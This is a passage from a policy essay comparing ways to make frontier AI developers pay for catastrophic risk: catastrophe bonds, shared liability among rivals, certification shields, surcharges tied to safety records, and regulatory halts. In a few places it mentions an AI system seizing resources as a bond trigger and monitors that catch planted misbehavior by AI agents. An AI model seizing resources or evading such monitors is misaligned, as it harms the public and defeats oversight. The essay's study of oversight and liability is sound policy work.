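or $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of cover. If five developers paid $10 million each, their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral in total. The authors think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

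The main difficulty is defining what triggers the release of the money. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly but might occur without harming anyone, or fail to occur in a real disaster. Using industry-wide losses above a set total as the trigger would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but would weaken each company's incentive to prevent harm. Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event move the money into escrow and a court later decide who gets it.

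The coupon on a developer's bonds would depend on its safety record, as measured by an index of its practices based on outside audits and tests. If a poor score raised the coupon from 10% to 14%, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year for its $100 million of cover. Bond investors would not inspect laboratories, so the incentive to improve safety would depend entirely on the index. Developers should not choose or pay whoever compiles it, or the bonds would have the conflict of interest that Weil criticizes in paid certifiers.

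AI bonds may also be harder to sell than hurricane bonds. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably bring down technology shares, so investors would lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. Reti and Weil answer that investors could hedge by betting against those shares. They add that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk is greater than developers or regulators assume.

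### Making rivals share the bill

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) describes shared residual liability, a proposal for AI inspired by the nuclear industry's second layer of cover, which all reactor owners pay for after a large accident. If a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would together owe the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI, according to an article in Lawfare. American banks' deposit insurance premiums also depend on risk.

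Suppose a developer does $150 billion of damage and can pay only $50 billion. Its competitors would owe the other $100 billion. A competitor with 40% of their combined riskiness would owe $40 billion, which gives it a strong reason to care how its rivals behave. An American reactor owner, by contrast, owes at most about $166 million per reactor.

The suggested measures reflect a company's size more than its conduct, so a developer with an excellent safety record would get no discount. Regulators could add safety records to the formula. If a good record cut the company's share from 40% to 30%, the company would save $10 billion after this disaster. But if the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected saving would be only $10 million a year.

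The few developers involved might also be unable to pay. They would have to raise more money than the nuclear program requires of anyone, just after a catastrophe that had probably sharply lowered their share prices and made lenders wary.

AI developers are well qualified to judge one another's safety, but as competitors they would be reluctant to open their laboratories to each other, and one might exaggerate another's faults to slow it down. An independent body like the nuclear industry's inspectorate could reduce both problems, and a mutual insurer could run it. Trout notes that American law shields insurers from much antitrust law, though a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

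### Certificates in place of liability

Other proposals would reward a good safety record with protection from lawsuits. The government would license private verifiers, and developers would hire one for certification. California's SB 813, as proposed, offered certified developers protection from tort liability. Connecticut enacted a milder version in 2026, a pilot program in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their standards faster.

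A full liability shield would be riskier than the Texas bond waiver. Texas could still sue a company that abandoned its wells, but people harmed by a certified AI developer would have no bond to draw on and no right to sue. The developer would also have little reason to take precautions that the certificate did not require.

Weil objects mainly to developers paying the verifier. Credit-rating agencies gave lenient ratings before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies selling the securities chose and paid them. An AI verifier that depends on developers for repeat business would face similar pressure to be lenient.

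To counter this, the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. It would also revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Weil replies that policing verifiers takes the same expertise that governments hoped to do without. Since catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could keep its license for years before a disaster exposed it.

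### What a bad record would cost

None of these proposals has a published scale of charges for a bad safety record. In a hypothetical case, a developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue would have to hold $10 billion of cover, and a bad record would raise its premium by 50%.

| Basic price of cover | Basic premium | Surcharge for a bad record | Surcharge as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
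| 2% | $200 million | $100 million | 0.15% |
| 6% | $600 million | $300 million | 0.46% |
| 10% | $1 billion | $500 million | 0.77% |

The 2% price is optimistic, given what insurers have told Trout. The $10 billion is also optimistic, because it is 20 times the amount at which he expects the market to start failing.

At 2%, the surcharge equals about 13 hours of revenue. Avoiding it would save enough to pay for some precautions. If better monitoring cost $30 million a year and restored the developer's good record, the developer would save $70 million. But the developer would rarely slow down to avoid the surcharge. If a new model would bring in $6.5 billion a year, releasing it a month late would cost about $540 million in revenue.

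An insurer would also have little reason to charge for the worst outcomes. Suppose a bad record means the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe is 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The expected harm to society rises by $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment rises by only $10 million because it never pays more than $10 billion. The $100 million surcharge is ten times what the insurer needs for this risk and a fifth of the extra harm. Competition among insurers would lower the surcharge unless a regulator set it.

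Two proposals would charge developers for harm that no insurer covers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure this harm and collect a compulsory fee based on risk. The risk would be estimated by surveying experts, including those at the developers, using a scoring system designed to reward honest answers. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. His proposal is closer to a charge based on safety records, because the damages depend on what a particular company did. But it could discourage developers from disclosing near misses, and it works only if someone suffers enough harm to sue.

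The cover would do more for victims of moderate disasters. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, and a policy of this size could have paid for all of it. The same policy would pay 2% of a $500 billion loss. If the developer also sold everything it owned for $100 billion, victims would still be $390 billion short. Only a government could pay that much, and it might choose not to.

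### No closing cost to secure

Decommissioning bonds are mostly a poor model for frontier AI developers, which have no closing cost comparable to plugging an oil well. Switching off their computers costs little, and the harm that worries regulators may never happen or may exceed any bond.

It is also unclear when a regulator could return the money. A regulator can return the bond for a well once it is plugged, but after a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy and modify them indefinitely. The Future of Life Institute proposes holding the developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after such a release. A regulator could hold a bond for the same period, but the five-year limit is a legal convenience, and the model could still cause harm afterward.

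Insolvency also matters less for AI developers than it does offshore. A rich developer may be more dangerous than a poor one, since it can afford to train and deploy more capable models. An AI developer's safety record has to predict accidents, as in insurance.

A few of a developer's obligations resemble clean-up. If the developer goes bankrupt, someone has to protect its unpublished weights from theft, keep its logs for investigators and handle reports from victims. After a break-in, it may owe the affected companies the cost of checking and repairing their systems. If that would cost $20 million, a $20 million bond makes sense, much as a larger bond does for an oil company with a spill still to clean up. These bonds would be small and would not address the catastrophes that motivate most of the proposals.

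### Who could afford the cover

A fixed requirement would burden small developers most. If every developer had to hold $10 billion of cover at a premium of 2%, the $200 million cost would be 0.3% of revenue for the company in the example, 4% for one with revenue of $5 billion and 40% for one with $500 million. Small companies would also probably pay a higher rate. If the law allowed captives, the largest developers could insure themselves, but smaller ones would need outside cover, which is barely available.

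Trout suggests that the required amount could rise with a developer's activity. If it rose in proportion to revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue would need about $77 million of cover and would pay $1.5 million a year for it. That is affordable, but it would leave more than 90% of a $1 billion loss uninsured, and small companies are the least able to pay the rest themselves.

A better approach would base the amount of cover on how much harm a developer's models could do, as judged by tests of their capabilities and by how freely they can act. A small company with a harmless product would then need little cover. One that planned to publish the weights of a dangerous model would need a great deal, and might have to give up the plan, which Weil regards as the intended result. This approach would still help large companies, because they can afford to build dangerous models and insure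 them. In Texas, compulsory bonds pushed many small oil companies out of the market, but those companies had left most of the abandoned wells, whereas nobody has shown that small AI developers are more careless than large ones.

### Charges compared with orders

A regulator that has found a serious fault could simply order the developer to fix it. A license could require working monitors before agents get internet access. The regulator could also stop deployment. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

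For the developer with $65 billion in revenue, a complete halt would cost about $178 million a day, so a week would cost more than 12 times the yearly surcharge. A halt also prevents harm while it lasts, whereas a developer that pays a surcharge can carry on as before. Orders are therefore the better response to a known, dangerous fault, and a regulator should not let a company pay an extra $100 million to keep running agents that it cannot monitor.

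Emergency orders need penalties large enough to deter developers from disobeying them. According to PolicyRisk, the bill's civil penalties for disobeying one are up to $10 million, which this developer earns in about 80 minutes. The possibility of prison for those responsible would probably be a stronger deterrent. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California's transparency law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

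But a halt is too drastic for most problems. If one developer's monitors catch 80% of planted misbehavior and another's catch 70%, no regulator would shut down the second, but an insurer could reasonably charge it more. An insurer can also refund a mistaken surcharge, while a mistaken halt may cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. Officials may therefore hesitate to order a halt until the evidence is overwhelming, when it may be too late. License conditions fall between a surcharge and a halt in severity, and a regulator can tighten them as a developer's safety record worsens.

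Compulsory insurance could also halt a developer without any official deciding to, because the developer would have to stop if no insurer would renew its policy. This would be welcome if insurers refused because they had found the developer dangerous, but they might instead be reducing all types of cover after losing money on hurricanes. Trout warns that stopping AI development merely because cover is unavailable would be a "pyrrhic victory". The law could require insurers to give several months' notice and their reasons, and could provide temporary cover through a compulsory pool. The regulator could then examine the reasons and decide whether the developer should stop.
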